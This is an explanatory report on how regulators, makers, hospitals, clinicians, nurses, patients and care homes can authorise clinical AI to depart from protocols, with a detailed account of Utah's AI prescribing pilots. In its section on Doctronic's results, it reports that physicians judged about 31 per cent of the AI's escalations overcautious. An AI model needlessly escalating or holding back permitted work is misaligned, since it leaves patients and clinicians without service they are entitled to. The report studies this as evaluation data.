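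The answer may change if something about the patient rules out drug A. For example, drug A might be a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, and the patient might have asthma. The FDA already treats a warning about this combination as exempt. If only one suitable alternative remains, software that recommends it alone could plausibly qualify for the exemption too, even though it isn't the guideline's usual first choice. The guideline may well make an exception for such patients, in which case the software has departed only from a local protocol that left the exception out.

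Advice based on patterns in old records has a weaker claim to exemption from device regulation. The FDA expects a specific diagnostic recommendation to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines. Kalimouttou's vasopressin rule at least appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but a product built on it would almost certainly be a device. The rule advises on septic shock hour by hour, which leaves the clinician little time to review its basis, and the guideline offers a reasonable alternative whenever the rule advises starting early.

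A simpler way for makers to give unconventional advice without clearance is to offer a ranked list. One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. It is exempt if, among other things, it shows the clinician how it selected the studies, how strong each one is and which fit the patient most closely. Such a ranking could easily put a drug above the guideline's first choice. The four criteria do not require software to agree with guidelines, but it must leave the clinician a real chance to disagree with it. Even so, a ranking still influences a busy doctor who seldom reads past the first line.

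### Intended use and planned changes

Software that counts as a medical device generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval for an intended use, unless the FDA has chosen not to enforce that requirement. The intended use specifies what the software does and for which patients, and it can include acting without a clinician. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives the examples of LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and ChestLink, which has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Each is authorised for only one narrow task, so ChestLink's approval would not allow its maker to sell it as a system that chooses treatment for pneumonia.

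A device's intended use limits its maker more than the doctor. US law leaves the practice of medicine to physicians and the states, so a doctor may generally use a legally marketed device for another purpose. The doctor and hospital then have to find their own evidence for that use, because the FDA has not assessed it.

AI devices also change after the regulator has assessed them, for instance when the maker retrains the model on new records. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. The maker may then make those changes without a new application.

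For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every six months and release a new version only if it detects at least as many cases as before, with no more false alarms. Such a plan would not cover adding antibiotic recommendations, because that would change the alarm's intended use. A permitted update could still change how often a system's advice differs from a hospital's protocol. The FDA judges whether the new version is safe and effective for its intended use and has no reason to compare it with that protocol, so the hospital must make the comparison.

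According to an opinion article in STAT News (2026), the FDA's process is structurally unfit for autonomous clinical AI because it was built for static products. Change control plans partly address this objection because they work for improvements that a maker can foresee and test. They are much less useful for a general-purpose language model whose behaviour may change in ways nobody listed.

### The duty to allow overrides in the European Union

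Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the hospital or other organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

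An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to these devices from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. A hospital therefore cannot yet rely on Article 14 when it buys a device, but it can ask for the same functions in the contract.

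Article 14 would let staff stop a system from departing from a protocol, but it does not authorise the system to depart. It also does not specify which staff may override the system. A maker could satisfy the design duty with a button that only a consultant's login activates, and a nurse who saw a dangerous dose at night would then have to find a consultant.

### What makers can permit

The maker's main document is the instructions for use, which state what the system is for and under what conditions it should work. For exempt software, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the information the system needs, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. These details help a clinician decide whether advice that differs from the protocol deserves attention. If the developers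 excluded dialysis patients from their studies, a kidney specialist has little reason to follow an unusual dose recommendation for a patient on dialysis.

A maker can also build limits into the product, such as a maximum dose that no hospital can raise. But it cannot give a hospital's staff permission to depart from the hospital's own protocol. A good result in the maker's validation study does not prove that the system will perform well elsewhere. Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that this was the lesson of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning tool. He argues that every health system should measure outcomes in its own patients.

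### Hospital committees and clinical safety officers

Hospitals own most protocols, so they can change them or write exceptions into them. In the US, a pharmacy and therapeutics committee usually decides which drugs the hospital stocks and how staff should use them, and the medical staff approve clinical policies. If an AI system is to start treatment under a standing order, the review by medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders described earlier is the obvious way to authorise it. A committee might let a system recommend a lower dose than the protocol's for patients with poor kidney function if a pharmacist confirms each change. The committee would record this permission in its minutes and in the approved protocol.

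Bergman advises hospitals to set up an oversight body that covers a tool from purchase to retirement, with procedures for escalation and for reporting harm. This body cannot extend a device's use beyond what a regulator cleared, or give staff powers that their licences do not include. Its approval also goes out of date. If it reviews protocols once a year, the maker may update a model twice between reviews, and small hospitals may have nobody who can tell whether the updates matter.

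In England, a named clinical safety officer does part of this work. NHS standards require both makers of health software (DCB0129) and organisations that deploy it (DCB0160) to have one. The officer is a registered clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, trained in managing clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it, and approves a safety case report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

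A dosing tool might create a hazard by recommending a full dose before the kidney result has arrived. The hospital could have the software withhold its advice until then. The safety officer can accept the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf, but this does not authorise a departure for any particular patient, which someone treating that patient still has to decide on.

### What a clinician's signature authorises

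When a doctor signs off on an advisory system's recommendation to depart from a protocol, the approval covers that action for that patient, not for the next patient with the same results. Repeated approvals do not change the protocol, so a doctor who keeps accepting the same departure has a reason to ask the hospital to amend it.

A doctor's signature is a safeguard only if the doctor examines the AI's advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that doctors sometimes add an inappropriate test or treatment after seeing AI advice. So although a signature shows who took responsibility, it is weak evidence that anyone checked the reasoning.

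State legislators have begun to require such checks, especially in mental health care. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of bills in all 50 states, found proposals in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts for real-time supervision or continuous monitoring of AI services. Bills in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada would require clinicians to verify AI output used in care. Illinois enacted one of these, HB 1806, in August 2025. It requires therapists to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Texas passed a broader law that year, SB 1188, which lets practitioners use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates.

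Other proposals would remove the signature requirement. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill, introduced in January 2025, that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Utah has waived some of its rules so that a company can use AI to renew prescriptions, and the state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) concludes that states will let AI support and sometimes deliver care, but will expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

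### Whether nurses may override

A system's decision often reaches the patient through a nurse, so nurses' authority matters. The FDA counts nurses among the professionals who can review advice from exempt software, but whether they may order treatment depends on state law, their licence and the hospital's policies.

Stopping an action should be considered separately from replacing it. If an AI system has set an insulin infusion and the patient's blood sugar is already low, the nurse should be able to pause the pump at once and call the prescriber. But choosing a new insulin dose is a treatment decision that many nurses have no authority to make. Nurses already follow this distinction when they question an unsafe order and withhold the drug while they seek advice.

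A hospital can write the power to pause into its protocol without waiting for legislation. It would also need to promise that nobody will be disciplined for pausing in good faith. A nurse who expects to have to justify every pause to a manager may let a doubtful dose go ahead, even if the software allows a pause. None of the state measures described here gives nurses this protection. Most concern the clinician who uses or supervises the AI, who may not be at the bedside.

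### The patient's consent and refusal

An adult with the mental capacity to decide can refuse a treatment even if the protocol, the doctor and the AI system all recommend it. Staff should record the refusal, the information they gave the patient and any alternative agreed on. Exclusions from quality targets in English general practice showed that such refusals are common.

A patient has less power to consent than to refuse. The patient can accept a departure that a clinician offers, but cannot require a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers harmful, and cannot waive the rules on who may prescribe. To give meaningful consent, the patient also needs to know that the proposed treatment is not the usual one, what the usual one is, and why the clinician prefers the alternative, so it is not enough to say that the computer suggests it.

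Patients may also want to know that AI was involved. California requires disclosure in some circumstances, and New York legislators have gone further with a bill that compares clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times article. Disclosure lets patients ask for a human opinion, but it does not help them judge the AI's advice. Patients who use AI because they cannot get an appointment have little choice.

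The FDA gives patients' judgement less weight than clinicians'. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a medical device, even if identical software for doctors would be exempt. However, the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

### Care homes and care at home

In a care home, the people present are often care workers with no authority to change treatment. In a patient's own home, there may be only a relative. If a system sends advice to them, there may be no clinician to catch its mistakes, so the permission has to specify whom they should contact.

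In England, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services, registers the manager of each care home or home-care agency. The registered manager is responsible for running the service day to day and making sure residents have suitable care plans. An AI system might use sensors and staff notes to recommend turning a frail resident every two hours instead of every four, to prevent pressure sores. The manager or a senior carer can usually assess the resident, agree the change with them and amend the care plan.

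The manager could not act in the same way on advice to stop the resident's diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Pausing it may well be sensible if the resident has diarrhoea on a hot day, but a prescriber must make that decision. The care worker should contact the GP or an out-of-hours service and record the answer. A prescriber could also leave written instructions in advance, such as to withhold the tablet and call if the resident has vomited twice in a day. Following such an instruction would not be a departure from the plan.

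Many residents have dementia, so it may be unclear who can consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on the decision, so a resident may be able to choose whether to have a flu vaccine but not whether to have surgery. People lack capacity for a decision if, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An AI system's risk score cannot establish whether a resident has capacity, because someone has to discuss the decision with the resident and help them take part in it.

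If the resident lacks capacity, an attorney whom the resident appointed in advance or a deputy whom a court appointed can consent to or refuse treatment within the limits of the appointment. Otherwise the people providing the care decide in the resident's best interests, after consulting relatives where practicable. A daughter who visits every day has a right to be heard, but she generally cannot authorise a departure without a formal appointment. Everyone must follow a valid advance decision to refuse a treatment.

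Some departures need permission from outside the care home. If a system recommends locking a resident's door at night because she wanders, locking it may deprive her of her liberty. Neither the manager nor the family can approve that alone, and the home must normally apply to the local authority.

US nursing homes also work from individual care plans. Federal rules require that a team including the attending physician, a registered nurse and a nurse aide prepare each plan. Residents take part where practicable and may refuse treatment, and state law determines who decides for those who cannot. In both countries, the system works only if someone answers the phone. Software that tells a care worker at 3 a.m. to consult a doctor has formally handed over the case, but this does not help the resident if the doctor does not call back until morning.

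### The proposal to license AI systems

No single layer of authorisation fits an autonomous system well, so some researchers would treat it more like a clinician. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes a licence for generative AI, which can perform many more tasks than the narrow devices the FDA usually assesses. According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the developer would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would specify the model's scope of practice.

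Penn LDI summarises a licensing scheme in which an AI system would first pass technical tests for each function, then work under supervision in accredited health systems, in a kind of residency. Its licence would name the functions it may perform, the patients it may serve and how much autonomy it has. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of those functions to allow locally and could withdraw them if quality fell. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could investigate complaints, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. Supervising clinicians and institutions would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers for lower-risk functions that the system performs with more autonomy.

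Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more specific proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system for a rural clinic would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period. Its first licence might allow it to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. A new federal office would certify such systems, and licences would last one or two years.

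The main attraction of licensing is that a system's permissions would grow with its experience in real clinics. Licensing would also separate general competence from local authority, as hospitals already do when they decide which procedures a licensed surgeon may perform. Hospitals could likewise decide when a system may depart from a protocol. For instance, the licence would allow the system to manage high blood pressure, and the hospital would decide whether it may start a second drug earlier than the protocol allows.

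Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, welcome the flexibility but doubt that it could replace central regulation, because someone must assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also consider responsibility for errors unresolved and question whether licensing bodies could develop the necessary AI expertise.

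The comparison with doctors has further limits. Exams are a reasonable test for people partly because candidates have also spent years treating patients under supervision. A model can pass them and still perform badly with incomplete notes or unfamiliar patients, so its assessment would have to rely mainly on the supervised period. Suspending a widely used model could also leave hundreds of clinics without a service on the same day, while suspending a doctor affects only one practice. A board might therefore hesitate to suspend a faulty model when the fault was affecting the most patients.

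Physicians' groups have objected to licensing AI. The American Medical Association has adopted a policy against licensing it as a physician, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reported that a lobbyist for independent physicians opposed an Iowa bill to license autonomous AI services, arguing that a trained human should serve as a safety check. Supporters replied that such services could fill gaps in areas with too few doctors. Doctors have a financial interest in the outcome, but this does not make their safety argument wrong.

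The Iowa bill came from the Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group, and its approach differs sharply from Bressman's. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would bar states from using regulation to protect the economic interests of existing human providers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would automatically receive a provisional two-year licence under the latest version, on its own sworn statement, if the state did not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

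A related draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group of state legislators that circulates model laws, would license companies to run AI services at several levels of autonomy. New licensees would start in a supervised programme that limited where they could operate and required them to report data. Each company would have a medical director, a physician who oversees its clinical scope and escalation procedures. But the state could adopt a rule that materially restricted what these services may do only if two-thirds of an advisory board voted for it and substantial evidence showed that the restriction was the least burdensome way to address a risk to patients.

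Bressman and Bergman would make developers prove that a system is ready before it works with less supervision. Cicero's automatic licence would let a company begin because a state office was slow, and ALEC's voting rule would make it hard to tighten the terms afterwards. These rules are a poor basis for permitting departures from protocols, because evidence about safety often arrives only after the system has treated many patients. A state licence also could not remove a federal duty. If the FDA considers the software a device, a state law that calls it a professional service does not change that.

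### Powers and records at each layer

| Layer | What it can authorise | What it cannot authorise | Where the permission is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sale for an intended use, and planned changes to the device | A departure for an individual patient | Clearance or approval, and any change control plan; often nothing for exempt software |
| Maker | Use within stated conditions and built-in limits | A breach of the hospital's protocol | Instructions for use |
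| Hospital | Local use, exceptions to its protocols and power for staff to pause the system | Powers beyond staff licences, or a wider regulatory clearance | Protocol and committee minutes; in England, also the safety case and hazard log |
| Prescribing clinician | A departure for one patient, within the hospital's rules | The same departure for future patients | Signed order and reason in the patient's record |
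| Nurse | A pause and escalation, where policy allows | A new treatment outside the nurse's authority | Nursing notes and override log |
| Patient or legal substitute | Refusal, or acceptance of an option that a clinician offers | Treatment that the clinician considers harmful | Consent or refusal in the record, or an advance decision |
| Care home manager | Changes to daily care, agreed with the resident or made in their best interests | A change to prescribed medicine, or a deprivation of liberty | Care plan |

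## Utah's prescribing pilots: how a state let AI act without a prescriber

Most of the licensing schemes above exist only as proposals. Utah already lets a few companies use AI to renew prescriptions, and since October 2026 one company has used it to issue first prescriptions. To allow this, the state suspended the licensing rules that would otherwise forbid it. The first pilot uses software from the start-up Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce called this pilot the first state-approved programme in the country in which AI can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

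### Regulatory mitigation agreements

The legal basis for the pilots is Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's commerce department. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company, under which the state temporarily stops enforcing named rules against the company. The agency responsible for those rules must also sign. For rules on health workers, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

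Each agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, and what the company will tell consumers and report to the state. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each. The office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The company must still follow any law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify.

Doctronic signed its agreement with the state in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is still titled a draft despite being signed. The licensing division agreed not to take action for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians named as the prescriber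 on these renewals if they have no direct contact with the patient, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who has never reviewed the case.

The state did not waive patients' right to sue or any federal law. The FDA declined to comment on the pilot and considered it outside its remit, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Permission to act without permission to depart

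Utah waived rules about who may authorise a prescription, but did not allow the AI to depart from a care protocol. Doctronic's software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a fixed list and a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The software may not change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. If a patient's case falls outside the rules, a physician decides.

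This arrangement is close to the British patient group direction, which also requires staff to escalate a case that doesn't fit the protocol instead of departing from it. Doctronic's software is an advisory system as long as a doctor approves every renewal in advance, and it will become an executing system if it later sends renewals straight to the pharmacy.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a clinician. Otherwise the patient answers questions about why they take the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software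 approves the renewal.

### The four prescribing pilots

Three more companies have since signed agreements to prescribe. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, renews prescriptions for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a summary of Legion's agreement. August AI refills medicines for long-term conditions, and Nolla Health treats acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes both of these agreements. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* give further details.

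| | Scope | Physician review | Agreement required | Reasons for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list of about 190 common drugs | Before issue for the first 250 patients (since changed), after issue for the next 1,000, then 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement | Conflicting information, clinical complexity, possible drug complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |
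| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs, excluding antipsychotics and benzodiazepines | Before issue for the first 250 requests, after issue for the next 1,000, then monthly random samples | Over 98%, then over 99% | Suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy or a patient's request |
| August AI | Refills of non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults | Before issue at first, after issue in later phases | No figure in Holland & Knight's summary | A worsening condition, mismatched records, any safety concern or a patient's request |
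| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and renewals of eight acne medicines applied to the skin | Before issue for the first 100 patients, weekly after issue for the next 400, then at least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Age under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment or a drug that is unsafe for the patient |

Nolla's app selects acne treatments rather than only renewing a doctor's decision. It bases its choice on the patient's medical history and a severity score, which it calculates from photographs of the face taken at five angles. This makes it the closest of the four to an autonomous system, although it can choose only from a short list and may not prescribe pills. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should prevent the AI from prescribing at all.

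The required agreement rates do not match the risk very closely. A lower rate for Nolla is defensible because the usual side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. But Doctronic's list includes drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and its agreement sets no numerical minimum. It requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI and to set "benchmarks" for this.

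### The count of 250 reviews

Sources differ on how many cases physicians must review before Doctronic's AI can act alone. Becker's Hospital Review and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both give the number as the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement signed in October 2025 sets a single count for the whole pilot, the first 250 patients.

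The state later changed the rule. According to the policy office's FAQ, each medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move. The reports of a separate count for each class did not match the signed agreement, but they are close to the current rule.

The change is an improvement because the list contains 190 drugs. If 250 patients had each renewed one drug, the average would have been little more than one case per drug, and most cases would probably have involved a few very common drugs. The AI could then have begun renewing a rarely used drug alone before any doctor had checked how it handled that drug. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups the state means, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But a class such as cardiovascular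 drugs contains dozens of medicines, and the AI could begin renewing a rare one alone after very few reviews of that drug.

### The medical board's call to suspend Doctronic

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the policy office on 20 April to recommend suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewals are not an administrative chore, because a clinician has to reassess the patient each time, check for side effects and new interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this, they said, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

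The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the policy office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They complained that the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, did not come from a public meeting. But they invited the board to review data from the pilot, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could assess them.

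The state's main argument was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it was not a reply to the board's objection to the later phases, when the AI would send renewals to pharmacies and doctors would review them all afterwards or only a sample. If each renewal needs a clinician's reassessment, a successful first phase does not remove that need, because clinicians were doing the reassessing in that phase. The state's position makes sense only if the AI's questions can replace that reassessment for the drugs on the list, which the pilot is meant to test.

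### The memorandum of 6 May

Two weeks later, the office addressed a more specific criticism of Doctronic's AI, which relied on Surescripts and on what patients told it and did not necessarily see their medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the AI could therefore miss failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. It could also miss that a doctor had stopped a drug if the prescription still looked active.

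The office considered three options:

- **Option A** would require access to the patient's electronic record, or a free telehealth appointment with a clinician, before the AI could renew anything.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit, and to record the reason if the patient declined. The patient could still get the renewal.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

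The office chose Option B. It worried mainly that Option A would limit access, because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no record to retrieve. It also argued that ordinary care often falls short of this standard. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office conceded, however, that a pharmacist meets the patient in person and may know them, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats.

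The weakest part of the argument concerns the drug list. The office reasoned that records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for several drugs that were on it:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill. Any worrying answer should send the case to a physician. Patients should start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and have a review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
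- **Corticosteroids** such as prednisone should never be renewed by the AI alone when the original prescription was for a short, tapering course. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic used for high blood pressure, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

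These conditions address a general worry about missing information with checks that a pharmacist or auditor can verify, but they are incomplete. Doctronic's original list also included ticagrelor, which can cause bleeding, and furosemide, which can lower potassium. The memorandum sets no matching conditions for either drug.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that patients had a doctor–patient relationship with it, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals in the pilot from the other two. It is unsettled how a court would treat such clauses.

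The state has since acted on at least part of the memorandum. The FAQ confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies, are no longer on the list. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, also lists better use of health records, clearer liability terms and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the pilot's improvements.

### The AMA's objection and the board's role in Nolla's pilot

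The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed the pilots from the start. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that using AI without a physician's input posed serious risks to patients and clinicians. In June, Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quoted him as fearing a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic tests.

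Utah says the pilots address a shortage and proceed only on evidence. Zach Boyd, director of the policy office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that refills were interesting both as a public health problem and as a way to use health workers efficiently. The office also stresses that a licensed physician's name remains on every prescription, and that it demands more evidence as the potential harm grows. It told Reason that it was exploring third-party auditors.

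Whyte was partly right about the direction. Nine months after announcing a pilot confined to renewals, the state authorised Nolla to diagnose acne and start treatment. On the same day it announced a pilot in which Expect Fitness uses AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. But the state kept these tasks narrow and chose treatments with a low risk of serious harm, so the expansion does not show that it has abandoned caution. Whyte told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own should meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubted they could.

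The medical board has gained influence since April. It set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the policy office, and the state asked in its slides for the board's help with about 40 new proposals. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before receiving approval, according to HealthDay, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. This gives the board a practical check it never had over Doctronic's launch, although it still cannot veto a pilot.

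### Results from Doctronic's first months

After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a clinician, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

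TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91 per cent of those. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of these escalations and considered the rest overcautious.

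Overall, the AI and the physicians agreed in about 85 per cent of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). An unnecessary escalation wastes time but is much less dangerous than an unsafe renewal, so the 91 per cent agreement on renewals matters more for safety. That rate would fall short of both Legion's 98 per cent bar and Nolla's 95 per cent.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the figures look better. If two doctors often differ over the same renewal, no system could match both of them 98 per cent of the time. But disagreement over whether a laboratory test is needed may also mean that the case was unsuitable for a quick renewal.

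### What 250 reviews can establish

A company that passes an agreement test has shown less than the percentage suggests. Suppose physicians agree with Legion's AI in 246 of its first 250 cases. The observed rate is 98.4 per cent, just enough to exceed 98 per cent. The true rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar cases, could be higher or lower. A standard way to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for it is Wilson's formula:

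(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.984), n is the number of cases (250), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 96.0 to 99.4 per cent, so physicians might disagree with the AI in anywhere from 1 case in 160 to 1 in 25.

A system with a true rate of 97 per cent would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99 per cent would fail about one time in nine. Legion's second stage is more informative because it has 1,000 cases. Agreement in 991 of them, the minimum needed to exceed 99 per cent, would be consistent with a true rate of about 98.3 to 99.5 per cent.

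Nolla's first stage gives a much rougher estimate. If its AI agreed with the physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could be between about 89 and 98 per cent. HealthDay reports that the stage covers 100 patients, but the policy office's FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot like Nolla's can leave it, which would make the estimate more precise. Testing the rule against missed hard stops also requires enough patients who should trigger one. If only ten of the first 100 patients had such a condition and the AI caught all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in the long run.

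Serious harm is harder still to measure because it should be rare. Suppose physicians review all 1,250 cases in the first two stages of Legion's pilot and find no serious harm. If the true rate were 2.4 serious harms per 1,000 cases, the chance of finding none would still be about 5 per cent, or (1 − 0.0024)¹²⁵⁰, so the review could not confidently rule out rates up to that level. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals would seriously harm about 240 patients.

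These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the AI stays the same. Neither assumption is safe, because a fault in how the AI handles one drug could affect every patient who takes it, and an update could change the AI's behaviour after the reviews are complete. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show.

### Agreement with a doctor and correct decisions

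Even a perfect agreement rate would not prove that the decisions were right. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and nobody retrieved the record, the AI and the physician could both approve an unsafe dose, and the case would count as a success.

A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too readily. Doctronic's agreement does not require its reviewers to be independent of the company or to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Nolla's use of two independent physicians is safer, particularly if neither sees the other's answer.

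Doctronic's application included a study, co-written by the company's founders, that compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81 per cent. So in at least 18 per cent of cases, the AI and the clinician proposed matching treatment despite different leading diagnoses. This may be harmless if both conditions need the same treatment, but the match does not show that either diagnosis was right.

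The agreement rate also depends on which cases the AI decides itself. If it escalates every difficult patient, physicians will agree with nearly all of its remaining decisions. Utah is right to have Doctronic report escalations and refusals as well as approvals, because a company could otherwise raise its agreement rate by having the AI decide fewer cases.

Researchers would have to follow the patients to find out whether the decisions were correct. They could compare hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses between patients who used the AI and similar patients who renewed their prescriptions as usual. The office said in its three-month report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

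A justified departure would lower a system's agreement rate, just as it would lower an adherence score. Utah avoids this problem for now because its renewal pilots do not allow departures.

### The pilots' status in December 2026

Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, the term does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether the pilot continues. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* had listed neither an extension nor an end to the pilot by early November, so it is unclear whether the waiver is still in force. If the state did not extend it, the ordinary licensing rules apply to the company again. There has also been no announcement that any of its medication groups has moved beyond the first phase.

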